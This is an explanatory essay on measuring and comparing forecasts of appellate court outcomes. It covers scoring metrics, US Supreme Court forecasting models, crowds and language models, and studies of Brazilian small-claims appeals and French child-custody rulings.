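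F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either is low. Its value depends on which outcome the researcher treats as the target, because it leaves out correct predictions of the other outcome. With reversals as the target, it leaves out d, the affirmances the model got right, and the model scores 0.48 against 0 for "always affirm". With affirmances as the target, "always affirm" scores slightly higher than the model, 0.95 against 0.93. Researchers often average the two F1 scores. The model scores 0.70 against 0.47 on a plain average, but only 0.88 against 0.85 when the average is weighted by the number of cases. A paper that reports F1 without specifying the version therefore omits important information.

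Balanced accuracy averages a model's success rate on reversals with its success rate on affirmances, so any rule that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. It doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing courts. For the same reason, it can hide a high share of false alarms when reversals are rare. A model can score 75 percent even if three out of five of its predicted reversals turn out to be affirmances.

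The Matthews correlation uses all four groups and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship between prediction and result. A model can't easily score well by favouring the common outcome, but you can't tell from a score of 0.42 alone whether the model misses reversals or predicts too many that don't happen.

Cohen's kappa asks how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. The model flags 15 percent of appeals and the court reverses 10 percent. If those choices were unrelated, they would still match in

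0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78,

or 78 percent of cases. The model matches in 87 percent, which is 9 of the 22 points left to gain, or 0.41. Jacob Cohen devised kappa for two people labelling the same material, with neither assumed to be right. That makes it a natural choice when a model decides appeals for itself, although a kappa of 0.41 can't tell anyone whose decisions were better. Kappa also depends on the base rate, so a difference between two courts' kappas may come from their caseloads.

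### Scoring probabilities

A flag throws away information, because an appeal with a 30 percent chance of success and one with an 80 percent chance both become "likely reversal". Suppose the model had given a probability for each of the 1,000 appeals and the researcher had flagged everything at 30 percent or more. The results might look like this:

| Stated chance of reversal | Appeals | Reversals | Observed rate |
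|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 10% | 250 | 28 | 11% |
| 30% | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| 80% | 50 | 32 | 64% |

A forecaster is well calibrated if the first and last columns match. This model is close in the first three rows and overconfident in the fourth. The table also shows how much accuracy depends on the cut-off for a flag. Using the same probabilities but flagging only appeals above 50 percent would raise accuracy from 87 to 91.4 percent, narrowly beating "always affirm", but the model would find 32 reversals instead of 60.

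Researchers often summarise such a table as an expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of cases in each row. Here it is only 1.3 percentage points, because most appeals are in rows where the two rates are close. The 16-point error in the last row has little effect on the average, although it affects the clients who were told they would probably win. The result also depends on how the researcher groups the forecasts. Stiglitz used ten groups for justices' votes but judged that his 56 Supreme Court cases could support three at most.

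Good calibration does not require much skill. If 10 percent of appeals end in reversal, a forecaster who gives every appeal a 10 percent chance of reversal is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a strong appeal from a weak one. The Brier score and the log score reflect both calibration and the ability to separate cases.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of reversal and y is 1 if the court reverses and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.070, a constant forecast of 10 percent scores 0.090, and "always affirm", treated as a forecast of zero, scores 0.100. All three scores are small because reversals are rare, so a Brier score means little unless it is compared with the constant forecast's score.

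The choice of baseline can make a model look much better than it is. Stiglitz compared his model's Brier score on votes, where lower is better, with that of a rule that gives every vote a 100 percent chance of being to reverse. The model scored 0.17 and the rule 0.35. About 65 percent of the votes that term were to reverse, so a forecaster who gave every vote a 65 percent chance would have scored about 0.23, reducing the model's lead from 0.18 to about 0.06. Nobody knew the exact rate in advance, but earlier terms would have given a reasonable guess.

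The log score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the result that happened. Lower is again better. The model in the table scores 0.242 and the constant forecast 0.325. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it penalizes confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives the actual result a 1 percent chance takes a penalty of 4.6, and one who gives it 0.1 percent takes 6.9. On the Brier score, both penalties are close to the maximum of 1. "Always affirm", forecast with complete certainty, has an infinite log score after its first reversal. This usefully discourages forecasters from claiming certainty, but it also means that one extreme mistake can outweigh hundreds of sensible forecasts.

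### Why votes are not separate tests

A Supreme Court forecaster can report accuracy on votes, which gives up to nine results per case. Many of those results take little extra information to predict. In the 2025 term, 23 of the Court's 57 decisions were unanimous, according to Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025*. Another 13 split six to three with the Court's three liberals in the minority. In those 36 cases, knowing the direction of the ruling and whether the Court was unanimous or split along this line was enough to determine all nine votes.

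Individual justices' votes are also easy to guess from one another. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh took the same side in 95 percent of the cases they both heard. Even Justices Thomas and Jackson, the pair who agreed least, agreed in 52 percent. A forecaster who correctly predicts Roberts's vote and assigns the same vote to Kavanaugh will add many correct predictions without learning anything new about the law or the case.

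Scoring votes instead of outcomes can change the headline score substantially. Seven decisions that term split five to four. A forecaster could get every vote right in the other 50 cases but put one member of the majority on the wrong side in each of those seven. Based on Supreme Court Report's count of the splits, that forecaster would be right about 501 of 508 votes, or 99 percent, but would name the wrong winner in seven cases and be right about only 88 percent of outcomes. In *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, Feldman (2026) also makes the converse point that a rule that always picks the petitioner, the side asking the Court to overturn the decision below, may find many winners while explaining little about the justices. Historically, that rule has been right at least 66 percent of the time.

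When a decision is unanimous, a forecaster who predicts the same outcome for every justice gets all nine votes right or all nine wrong. In a court that usually reverses, a forecaster who leans towards "reverse" will therefore get many unanimous decisions entirely right. The unanimity rate depends on the definition. For the 2024 term, Truscott and Feldman's *Download the SCOTUSblog Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* puts it at 42 percent of opinions, while *The Statistics* gives 33 percent. The lower figure leaves out cases in which a justice accepted the result but not the Court's full opinion. That probably explains most of the gap, but the distinction doesn't matter for predicting votes to affirm or reverse.

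Since votes in a case tend to be right or wrong together, they also carry less evidence than their number suggests. A common approximation is

effective number of votes = total votes / [1 + (m − 1)r],

where m is the number of votes per case and r is the correlation between two predictions in the same case being correct. Sixty cases produce 540 votes. If r is 0.4 (an assumed figure), they are worth about 129 independent votes, and the margin of error on a score of 75 percent doubles from 3.7 to 7.5 points. If r is 1, they are worth 60. Researchers can avoid guessing r by resampling whole cases, with all their votes, when they estimate the uncertainty. Even that may be slightly optimistic, because cases in the same term share influences such as public mood and relations among the justices.

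### How much a small sample can show

The usual margin of error, p ± 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n], breaks down in small samples. Stiglitz's model was right about all three due process cases in its test term, and the formula gives that score a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, behaves more sensibly:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the share of correct predictions, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For three correct predictions out of three, the interval runs from 44 to 100 percent, so a perfect score is compatible with a model that is wrong more often than right. The formula assumes independent results, so it suits case outcomes much better than individual votes.

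A confidence interval also helps with judging calibration. In the last row of the calibration table, the court reversed 32 of the 50 appeals to which the model had given an 80 percent chance of reversal. The Wilson interval for the true rate runs from 50 to 76 percent, which excludes 80. The overconfidence is therefore probably real, although in a table with many rows, one or two intervals will exclude the predicted rate by chance. If the row had contained only 10 appeals, a similar gap would have been very weak evidence of overconfidence.

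The interval is still wide for a whole Supreme Court term. Stiglitz's model predicted 46 of 56 cases correctly, or 82 percent, with an interval from 70 to 90 percent. "Always reverse" got 41 of the same cases right, or 73 percent, which is within that interval. Because both were tested on the same cases, a sharper test is to compare them only on the nine where their predictions differed. The model correctly predicted seven affirmances and mistook two reversals for affirmances. Nine fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 18 percent of the time. The term's results are encouraging, but it would take several more terms like it to establish that the model is better than "always reverse" at predicting which side wins.

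## Forecasting the US Supreme Court: models, experts and crowds

### The 2002 contest

The best-known test of a forecasting model against legal experts covered the Supreme Court's 2002 term. *Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) collected forecasts for every argued case before oral argument, from a statistical model and from a group of 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers. Each expert predicted only cases in their own field.

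The model was a classification tree, which predicts a case's outcome from the answers to a series of simple questions. The questions might be whether the decision below was liberal or conservative, then which circuit it came from, then whether the petitioner had raised a constitutional claim. The model used six such facts about each case and no information about the legal arguments.

The model predicted 75 percent of case outcomes correctly, against 59 percent for the experts. On individual votes, both were right 67 to 68 percent of the time, so the experts' mistakes must have fallen more often on the votes that decided cases. The 59 percent figure comes from scoring each expert's prediction separately. Scoring the experts' majority view in each case raises it to 66 percent, according to Stiglitz, which closes nearly half the gap. The Court was deciding fewer than 90 cases a year at the time,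 so the remaining nine-point gap amounted to eight cases at most.

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, report that the Court reversed in 63 percent of cases over 35 recent terms. If the 2002 term was typical, the model's 75 percent accuracy was about 12 points higher than it would have been by predicting reversal in every case. The pooled experts beat that baseline by 3 points, and the average expert fell below it. The reversal rate for that term may have been different, though, and a rate a few points higher would erase the pooled experts' advantage.

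Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, concluded from the contest that scholars should test their theories of judging on future decisions as well as past ones. Their own model was poorly suited to a long run of such tests because it worked only for one fixed set of nine justices. Those nine had served together since 1994, an unusually long time, and the model no longer applied once two of them left in 2005 and 2006.

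### Two centuries of decisions

Katz and colleagues wanted a model that would keep working as justices joined and left the Court. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. The inputs came from the Supreme Court Database, a hand-coded record of the Court's cases, and included the issue, the types of party, the court of origin and the reason the justices gave for taking the case. The researchers added figures on each justice's record, such as how often the justice had voted to reverse, voted in a liberal direction or dissented, compared with the Court as a whole.

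They then predicted the Court's decisions term by term from 1816 to 2015, training the forest only on earlier terms each time. Across about 28,000 cases and 240,000 votes, the model correctly predicted 70.2 percent of outcomes and 71.9 percent of votes.

Choosing a baseline for two centuries is harder than for one term, because the Court affirmed more often than it reversed for most of its history but now reverses more often. Neither "always reverse" nor "always affirm" would do well throughout. Katz and colleagues used a rule that predicts whichever result was more common over the previous ten terms. It got 67.5 percent of cases and 66.2 percent of votes right, and the model beat it by 2.7 points on cases and 5.7 on votes. They chose the ten-term window because it worked nearly best over the whole period, which gave the rule some benefit of hindsight.

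A lead of 2.7 percentage points over 28,000 cases is about 750 extra correct predictions, far too many to attribute to chance. But justices who died long ago decided most of those cases. Under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005, the model's performance dipped relative to both the ten-term rule and "always reverse". The 70 percent accuracy is therefore good evidence that the Court's behaviour has had stable patterns over its history, but it gives little reason to think this model can help anyone forecast the present Court.

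The model also uses the time between argument and decision, which isn't fully known until the Court rules. This input is useful because quick decisions tend to be unanimous. In three recent terms, nearly all of the ten fastest decisions were 9–0. Katz and colleagues correctly reply that a forecaster can update the figure each week while a case is pending, but it isn't yet available to a client who wants advice the day after the argument.

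### The FantasySCOTUS crowd

In 2009 Josh Blackman, a law professor who helped build that model, started FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which anyone can predict how each justice will vote. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman 2017) analyzes the league's records for the 2011 to 2016 terms, when more than 7,000 people made over 600,000 predictions in 425 cases. The average player took part in 1.09 terms, and only six people played in all six terms.

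With a membership this unstable, a researcher can define "the crowd" as every player, only those who have already predicted some minimum number of cases, or only those with the best record so far. The study tested more than 275,000 combinations of such rules, using only the information about players available at each date. Crowds in general beat the naive baseline, and the best correctly predicted 80.8 percent of cases.

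That figure is the one most often quoted, and it is probably a little high as a guide to future performance. Nobody could have known in 2011 which of 275,000 recipes would prove most accurate, and the best of so many will have owed some of its accuracy to luck. Still, the figure is nearly 18 points above the long-run reversal rate of 63 percent. Even if the Court reversed somewhat more often in those six terms, choosing the best recipe in hindsight is unlikely to account for all of the difference.

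More recently, the crowd predicted 83 percent of cases correctly in the 2023 term and 76 percent (42 of 55) in the 2024 term, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). Always predicting reversal would have been correct in about 73 percent of the 2024 cases, so the crowd did better by only a case or two.

The winner that year, Kirill Muzyka, was a master's student in political science from St. Petersburg with no legal training in the United States. He scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points, at ten points a vote, which implies that he predicted about 98 percent of votes correctly. The best score among many players is partly luck, and players can revise their forecasts until the decision comes out, but his score suggests that an attentive person can predict a good deal from public material. Muzyka relied mainly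 on oral argument, and listened especially for friendly questions, because the justices press both sides on weak points but rarely help an advocate they mean to vote against. He found technical cases about statutes harder to predict than famous constitutional ones, because the justices often seemed undecided in the technical cases.

### A language model trained on briefs and arguments

Stiglitz asked whether a newer kind of model could match the crowd. His two aims made this harder. The model had to work from the documents in a case, without a team coding each one by hand, and it had to forecast the outcome when oral argument ended. It could not use newspaper commentary or the date of the decision.

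Stiglitz collected lower-court decisions, briefs and argument transcripts for about 1,000 cases from the 2010 term onwards. He used large language models to turn each set of documents into a structured summary of the legal question, the consequences of adopting one rule rather than another, how often each justice questioned each side, how hostile the questions were and who interrupted whom. He then trained Llama 3.1 on the 2010 to 2023 terms, with each example pairing one case with one justice and that justice's vote. He held out the whole 2024 term for testing.

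The trained model estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse, and a simulation turns the nine probabilities into a forecast for the case. In each of 10,000 rounds, the program draws a vote for every justice and records which side won. The share of rounds that end in reversal is the estimated probability that the Court will reverse.

The draws can't be independent, because justices' votes tend to move together. If each of nine justices had a 60 percent chance of voting to reverse and they voted independently, a majority would reverse 73 percent of the time. If they always voted as a bloc, the figure would be 60 percent. Stiglitz's simulation falls between these extremes. It applies a shared random effect to the votes in each round, and he set the strength of that effect using cases outside the test term.

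Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the test term opened, so the model couldn't have memorised the rulings. But if the training data for any of the language models that wrote the summaries included information about the rulings, that model's account of what was at stake in a case might have hinted at the result.

Stiglitz also retrained the older models and ran them on the 2024 term, so they can be compared on nearly the same cases. He had to simplify Ruger and colleagues' model slightly because the Court's membership had changed.

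| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes | Cases | Lead over "always reverse" on cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always reverse" | 65% | 73% | – |
| Ruger and colleagues' model | 68% | 72% | −1 point |
| Katz and colleagues' model | 68% | 75% | +2 points |
| Katz model, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% | 0 |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% | +9 points |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% | −2 points |
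| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% | +3 points |

Every forecaster in the table beat the baseline at predicting votes. The 2002 model fell just below the baseline at predicting case outcomes, and the Katz model's small lead there disappeared when information that arrives after argument was excluded. Stiglitz's model was the only one with a sizeable lead on cases, but the comparison of the nine cases in which it departed from "always reverse" showed that one term is not enough to rule out luck.

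### Worse on votes, better on cases

The crowd predicted more votes correctly than Stiglitz's model but fewer winners. This can happen because one wrong vote can change the predicted winner in a 5–4 case, while a forecaster can get several votes wrong in a lopsided case and still name the winner. For example, someone who predicts a 5–4 reversal when the Court reverses 9–0 gets four votes wrong but the winner right. Across one 9–0 case and one 5–4 case, one forecaster could get 13 of 18 votes and both winners right, while another gets 17 votes but only one winner right.

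In the 23 unanimous decisions, the model got only 75 percent of votes right but 87 percent of winners. (That implies three wrong winners. Stiglitz's text elsewhere lists five unanimous affirmances that the model missed, so one of the two counts must be off.)

His breakdown of results by margin also allows a comparison between the model and the crowd. Of the 54 cases it covers, the model correctly predicted the winner in 44 and the crowd in 42. They were equally accurate within each group of unanimous, 6–3 and 5–4 decisions. The model's two-case lead came from one case decided 8–1 and one decided 7–2.

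A fairer reading of the result is that the model matched human forecasters on case outcomes but still trailed them on votes. Stiglitz presents it as the model surpassing them at the case level, but two cases are too few to support that claim, particularly when the same crowd had scored 83 percent the year before. Matching the players on outcomes was still an achievement, since they could read the commentary, watch how long the justices were taking and change their predictions up to the day of the decision.

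### How far to trust its probabilities

The model's probabilities were off by about 6 percentage points on average for individual votes and 9 points for case outcomes. Both figures are respectable, though the second is based on only 56 cases.

The model's Brier score at the case level was 0.16. A forecaster who gave every case a 73 percent chance of reversal, the actual rate that term, would have scored about 0.20, so the model's probabilities carried some information about which cases would be reversed.

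Whenever the model gave an outcome a probability of at least 75 percent, that outcome occurred. This is encouraging for lawyers, but it doesn't show that the probabilities were accurate. A long run of 80 percent forecasts should include some failures, so a perfect record would mean that the model's probabilities were too low.

### What oral argument adds

In 2005 Chief Justice Roberts published a study of 28 cases in which the side that got more questions from the justices lost 86 percent of the time. The study did not measure how much oral argument improves a forecast based on the briefs. To measure this, Stiglitz trained a second version of his model on the same cases as the first, but left out all information about oral argument.

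Without information from oral argument, the model's accuracy fell from 74 to 70 percent on votes and from 82 to 71 percent on cases. It predicted 40 case outcomes correctly, down from 46 and one fewer than "always reverse". Of the 15 affirmances in the test term, the full model correctly predicted seven, and the version without argument predicted three. With less information, the model leaned more toward reversal, the Court's usual outcome. In this term, its entire advantage over "always reverse" in predicting case outcomes therefore came from oral argument.

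A justice who arrives with a firm view may reveal it through questions, so the transcript can help a forecaster even if the argument made no difference to the result. Testing whether advocates changed the justices' minds would require some record of how the justices leaned beforehand.

The effect differed greatly between justices. Accuracy rose by ten points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch. Without the argument, the model predicted only about 55 percent of Gorsuch's votes correctly. For Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh, the argument made almost no difference or made the forecasts slightly worse. Muzyka had named Alito, Sotomayor and Jackson among the justices who clearly signal their positions from the bench. Either the model missed signals in Alito's questions that a good listener can hear, or it had already learned the same information from his voting record.

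### Which justices and cases were predictable

Stiglitz reports that Sotomayor and Jackson were the easiest justices to predict, at 86 percent, and Alito the hardest, at 67 percent. Those scores reflect both the model's skill and how often each justice votes to reverse. We can use his precision and recall figures to calculate how many times each justice voted to reverse, and therefore the score from predicting "reverse" every time.

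| Justice | Model | "Always reverse" | Votes gained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86% | 70% | 9 |
| Jackson | 86% | 71% | 8 |
| Gorsuch | 70% | 55% | 8 |
| Alito | 67% | 56% | 6 |
| Thomas | 70% | 59% | 6 |
| Kagan | 71% | 64% | 4 |
| Barrett | 70% | 66% | 2 |
| Roberts | 77% | 73% | 2 |
| Kavanaugh | 74% | 74% | 0 |

Roberts and Kavanaugh look fairly predictable in the raw scores mostly because they voted to reverse in nearly three cases out of four. For Kavanaugh, the model did no better than guessing "reverse" every time. It improved on that kind of simple guess much more for Gorsuch and Alito, whose votes were close to evenly divided between affirming and reversing.

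Each row is based on 53 to 57 votes, so most of the differences could be noise. In Stiglitz's tests, Sotomayor's accuracy differed from that of Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Gorsuch by more than chance would usually produce, though sometimes only barely, and it did not clearly differ from Kagan's. Even the clearer results are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because nine justices make 36 pairs and a few will look different by chance.

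In *Thompson v. United States*, the model predicted that Alito and Thomas would uphold a conviction for making false statements to a bank regulator, probably because both tend to side with prosecutors. But they joined the other justices in reversing, reasoning that the statute punishes false statements and doesn't mention misleading ones. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the model predicted that the same two justices would favour websites challenging a Texas age-verification law, but they voted to uphold it. Stiglitz suggests that the model gave too much weight to the justices' politics in the first case and to their past support for free-speech claims in the second. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and different votes would have led to different explanations.

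The model did worst on criminal procedure, where it predicted six of ten outcomes correctly. It got all eight civil rights cases right and 11 of the 12 on judicial power. These samples are so small that six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31 to 83 percent. In the 16 cases on economic activity, the model predicted reversal every time, so its 75 percent accuracy there was the Court's reversal rate. More than a quarter of its correct outcomes for the term came from these cases, where it added nothing to a baseline of always predicting reversal. It also matched that baseline exactly in criminal procedure.

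The model predicted 90 percent of June decisions correctly, compared with 67 percent of those from March, April and May. This was surprising because the Court tends to release its most contested decisions in June. Many of the big June cases divide the justices along familiar political lines, which makes them both controversial and easy to forecast. The results by margin fit this explanation, as the model predicted the winner in eight of nine 6–3 decisions but only six of ten 7–2 decisions, where the coalitions were less usual. Muzyka had made a similar point about technical cases from his own experience.

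### General language models as forecasters

Stiglitz's approach needs a training set and someone who knows how to train a model. Giving a general language model the case papers and asking for a prediction is far easier. In April 2026 Blackman wrote in *Justice Alito*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, that AI had "completely obliterated all of our work", meaning both the league and the algorithm he had built with Katz and Bommarito. Coding each case for the algorithm had taken too long, and he thought an AI agent would now predict a case far more accurately, though he gave no scores.

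In an early attempt, *Blind Judgement* (Hamilton, 2023) trained nine copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each on the opinions of one justice who sat between 2010 and 2016. Each copy received a short description of a case, wrote an opinion and voted. Together the nine got 60 percent of 96 cases right, with a kappa of about 0.18, while a single copy trained on majority opinions got 54 percent. The simulated justices cited precedents that didn't exist. The case descriptions came from the syllabus that the Court issues with its decision, so they may have leaked the outcome. Even so, the system's accuracy was below the Court's long-run reversal rate.

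Prompted models have since done much better. Stiglitz cites work by Amit Haim and colleagues in which several such models correctly predicted between 76 and 82 percent of cases in the 2023 term, just short of the crowd's 83 percent. Those rulings were public by the summer of 2024, so the result is convincing only for models whose training data ended before then.

Stillwell and Harrington avoided most of that problem by using the 2025 term. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case, and all four models came out before the term opened in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions with what Stillwell and Harrington call surprising accuracy. But the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because much of their success with individual votes reflected the ordinary division between conservative and liberal justices and depended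 little on analysis of the case.

A rough calculation shows how many votes a forecaster could get right by assuming that the justices always divide this way. Supreme Court Report counted 23 unanimous decisions that term and 13 in which the three liberals alone dissented. A forecaster who named the right winner in all 36 but always predicted that the three liberals alone would dissent would get all nine votes right in each of the 13 split decisions and six of nine in each unanimous one. That is 255 of 324 votes, or 79 percent. A model's score on votes should therefore be compared with that of an ideological rule as well as with that of "always reverse".

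The models made a similar mistake to this forecaster's, predicting too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds. This may be because language models are trained on news coverage and commentary, which focus on cases that split the Court along party lines and give much less space to unanimous rulings about who may bring a lawsuit. Press coverage can't be the only reason, though, because Stiglitz's model, which was trained on every case in proportion, also predicted unanimous votes too rarely. The justices can agree on jurisdiction or procedure in ways that are hard to foresee from the political stakes of a dispute.

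The four models date from 2025, and later models may not make the same errors. The weakness in the scoring will remain, because any model trained on information about the justices' politics can use it to get credit for correct votes.

### SCOTUSbot and its challengers

*The Economist* built SCOTUSbot, which creates a "digital twin" of each justice from that justice's votes, speeches and writings, then uses the nine twins to predict a case. In late May 2026, before the most prominent decisions of the term, The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) published several of the bot's forecasts. It predicted that President Trump would lose 8–1 in *Trump v. Barbara*, on whether he could deny citizenship to some children born in the United States. It also predicted that he would lose 7–2 or 6–3 in *Trump v. Cook*, on removing a governor of the Federal Reserve,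 and win in *Trump v. Slaughter*, on dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

The Economist's forecast in *Slaughter* separated prediction from legal judgment. The magazine thought the commissioner appeared to have the stronger argument, since a statute and a 1935 precedent protected her from arbitrary dismissal. It still expected her to lose, because conservative lawyers had long wanted that precedent overturned and the Court now had a majority that shared their view.

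The bot correctly predicted the winner of the citizenship case. Schramm (2026), in *How did Trump do in the most recent U.S. Supreme Court term?*, lists birthright citizenship among the president's high-profile defeats. But this was an easy test. Before the argument, a *Washington Post* analysis had called the administration's chances extremely low, so a loss was the obvious forecast for a person too.

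The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open ran the *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* with *The Economist*, inviting anyone to predict selected cases from the term and try to beat the language models. Scoring people and models on the same cases gives a better comparison than scoring them on different ones, provided that both forecast on the same date. But the challenge emphasizes headline cases, so its scores can't be assumed to hold for the whole docket. Stiglitz's June results suggest that such cases are easier than average, and Stillwell and Harrington's suggest that language models exaggerate the division most often in these cases. *The Economist* describes two earlier versions of the bot as "reasonably accurate" on important rulings, but a count of correct and incorrect predictions would make that judgment easier to assess.

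### Simple rules and the sound of the argument

If most of Stiglitz's advantage came from oral argument, a much simpler program might capture some of it by counting words and remarks. Feldman tested this on the 56 signed decisions, containing 495 votes, from cases argued between October 2025 and April 2026. The analysis measures how many words the justices directed at each side, how many times they spoke to each, and how far each justice's questioning departed from their usual habits. It compares these measures with Martin–Quinn scores, which place the justices on a line from liberal to conservative based on how they have voted together, and with models that combine the two.

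An ideology score is fixed before the argument, so on its own it can suggest which justices will vote together but not which side the Court favors. The justices' questions at argument can suggest the favored side, though some justices press hardest on the argument they hope to accept. The rule "always pick the petitioner" uses neither measure, and counting the words in the questions is worthwhile only if it predicts more accurately than that rule.

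Oral arguments were an uneven guide to the term's decisions. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, reporters left the argument expecting the conservative majority to weaken the Voting Rights Act, and it did. In *Trump v. Barbara*, the likely winner was clear, but it was harder to predict which justices would side with the winner. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, and justices from both sides of the Court supported the result.

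After the argument in *Chatrie*, the geofence case, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to let police use the warrants and had not embraced Chatrie's constitutional challenge. The three legal AI platforms in the National Law Review experiment, which also made their forecasts after the argument, all predicted reversal. The justices ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search.

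## Forecasting ordinary appeals in other courts

Most appeals end in courts other than the US Supreme Court, and the decision below usually stands. Researchers have far more cases to learn from in these courts than at the Supreme Court, but "always affirm" is a much harder rule to beat. Agrawal, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Affirm or Reverse?*, used the text of lower-court decisions to predict whether US circuit courts would affirm or reverse, and were right 79 percent of the time. That would beat "always affirm" on the published opinions in the Songer database but fall well short of it on all federal appeals in 2025.

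### Small claims appeals in Brazil

A much larger study comes from Brazil's federal small claims courts, where about two thirds of cases concern social security or welfare benefits. A typical claimant is poor and was denied a monthly payment by the government. Three-judge panels hear the appeals. de Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals*, collected 765,602 of these appeals from six states. The panels affirmed 79 percent of them. The study counted partial reversals as reversals.

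The models use only the trial court's ruling, which the losing side has before it decides whether to appeal, so their predictions are real forecasts made early. The researchers also split the appeals by date, training the models on 612,961 decided up to March 2018 and testing them on 76,299 from the next two years. They criticised earlier work for dividing cases at random. One of their examples was *Predicting Brazilian Court Decisions* (Lage-Freitas, Allende-Cid and colleagues, 2022), which reported an F1 score of about 80 percent on 4,043 cases from another Brazilian court.

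For comparison, 22 experts predicted the results of 690 randomly chosen appeals from the same text the models were given. Five were federal judges and 17 were judges' clerks. They averaged 11 years' experience in the federal courts, including eight years in small claims. Only one expert assessed each appeal.

The table compares the experts with three kinds of neural network. ULMFiT is an older design that processes a text word by word, BERT processes it in chunks, and Big Bird can process most rulings whole.

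| Forecaster | Matthews correlation on the 690 appeals | 99% interval | Matthews correlation on the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.23 | – |
| ULMFiT (both directions) | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 | 0.37 |
| BERT | 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Big Bird | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.28 | 0.26 |

The best model's 0.37 and the experts' 0.13, which the study's summary compares, come from different sets of appeals. On the 690 appeals common to both sets, the gap is slightly smaller but still large. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino write that every model scored above the top of the experts' interval. That is true on the full test set, but on the shared appeals Big Bird's score falls inside the interval, so its lead over the experts could be luck.

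They chose the Matthews correlation because accuracy and F1 can overstate a model's skill when most appeals end the same way. In this study, the choice of measure determines whether the model and the experts appear to have any skill. Suppose the best model and the experts had each flagged 21 percent of the 690 appeals as reversals, the same share that the panels reversed. Correlations of 0.34 and 0.13 would then mean that 48 percent of the model's flags and 31 percent of the experts' were right, compared with 21 percent for flags placed at random. Overall accuracy would be about 78 percent for the model and 71 percent for the experts. Predicting that every appeal would be affirmed would be more accurate than either, at 79 percent, but the model's flags would still be much more useful to a claimant worried about paying the other side's costs.

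The experts did poorly, but they saw only the ruling being appealed, while a judge hearing an appeal also reads the appellant's arguments. The models worked under the same limit, but they had been trained on the outcomes of more than 600,000 earlier appeals. The experts also worked alone. In the 2002 Supreme Court contest, taking the majority view of the experts in each case raised their score by seven points, and pooling might have helped here too. The result is good evidence that a trained model can screen trial rulings better than one experienced person can, but it provides little evidence of how well the same people would judge a complete appeal.

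### Child custody in France: does it matter who decides?

The Brazilian models took no account of which judges would hear the appeal. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) set out to measure how much the judge matters, using French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. The French Civil Code lists factors for judges to consider in these cases but doesn't rank them, so judges have a lot of freedom. Under French law, anyone who reuses judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions can face up to five years in prison, so Zambrano replaced each name with a seven-letter dictionary word and kept the real names separate from the outcomes throughout.

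The data cover 18,937 rulings, one per child, from 10,306 cases. The child went to the mother in 67 percent of rulings and to the father in 22 percent, and the parents shared custody in the rest. A language model, Llama 3.3, read each decision and filled in a form with details such as what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted, any history of abuse, and who lived near the school. Simpler classifiers then predicted the outcome from the form.

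Zambrano trained a "specialist" model for each of the 13 presiding judges with more than 300 rulings, and a "generalist" model on the 11,975 rulings of all the other judges. If judges were interchangeable, the generalist should do at least as well as a specialist on any judge's cases, since it was trained on between 15 and 39 times as many rulings.

The best specialist's headline F1 score of 92.85 comes from 63 rulings by one judge in Lyon, while the generalist's 82.63 comes from 2,376 rulings by other judges. When Zambrano changed the mix of outcomes in the training data and repeated the test, that specialist's score fell to 86.5. The generalist scored 88.6 on the same 63 rulings.

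Fortunately, the study also tests both models on the same judge's cases, using three standard algorithms. With the first, a random forest, the specialist won for all 13 judges, by an average of about 5 points. With each of the other two it won for nine of the 13, and the average leads were about 3 and 6 points. (These are macro F1 scores, which give the three outcomes equal weight.)

Always predicting "mother" would score about 27. The random-forest generalist averaged 79 on the 13 judges, none of whose rulings it had seen in training. So most of what the models could predict was common to French judges, and knowing the judge added a little. The parents' requests and the child's wishes mattered most. Without this information, the generalist's score on its own test cases fell from 79 to 61.

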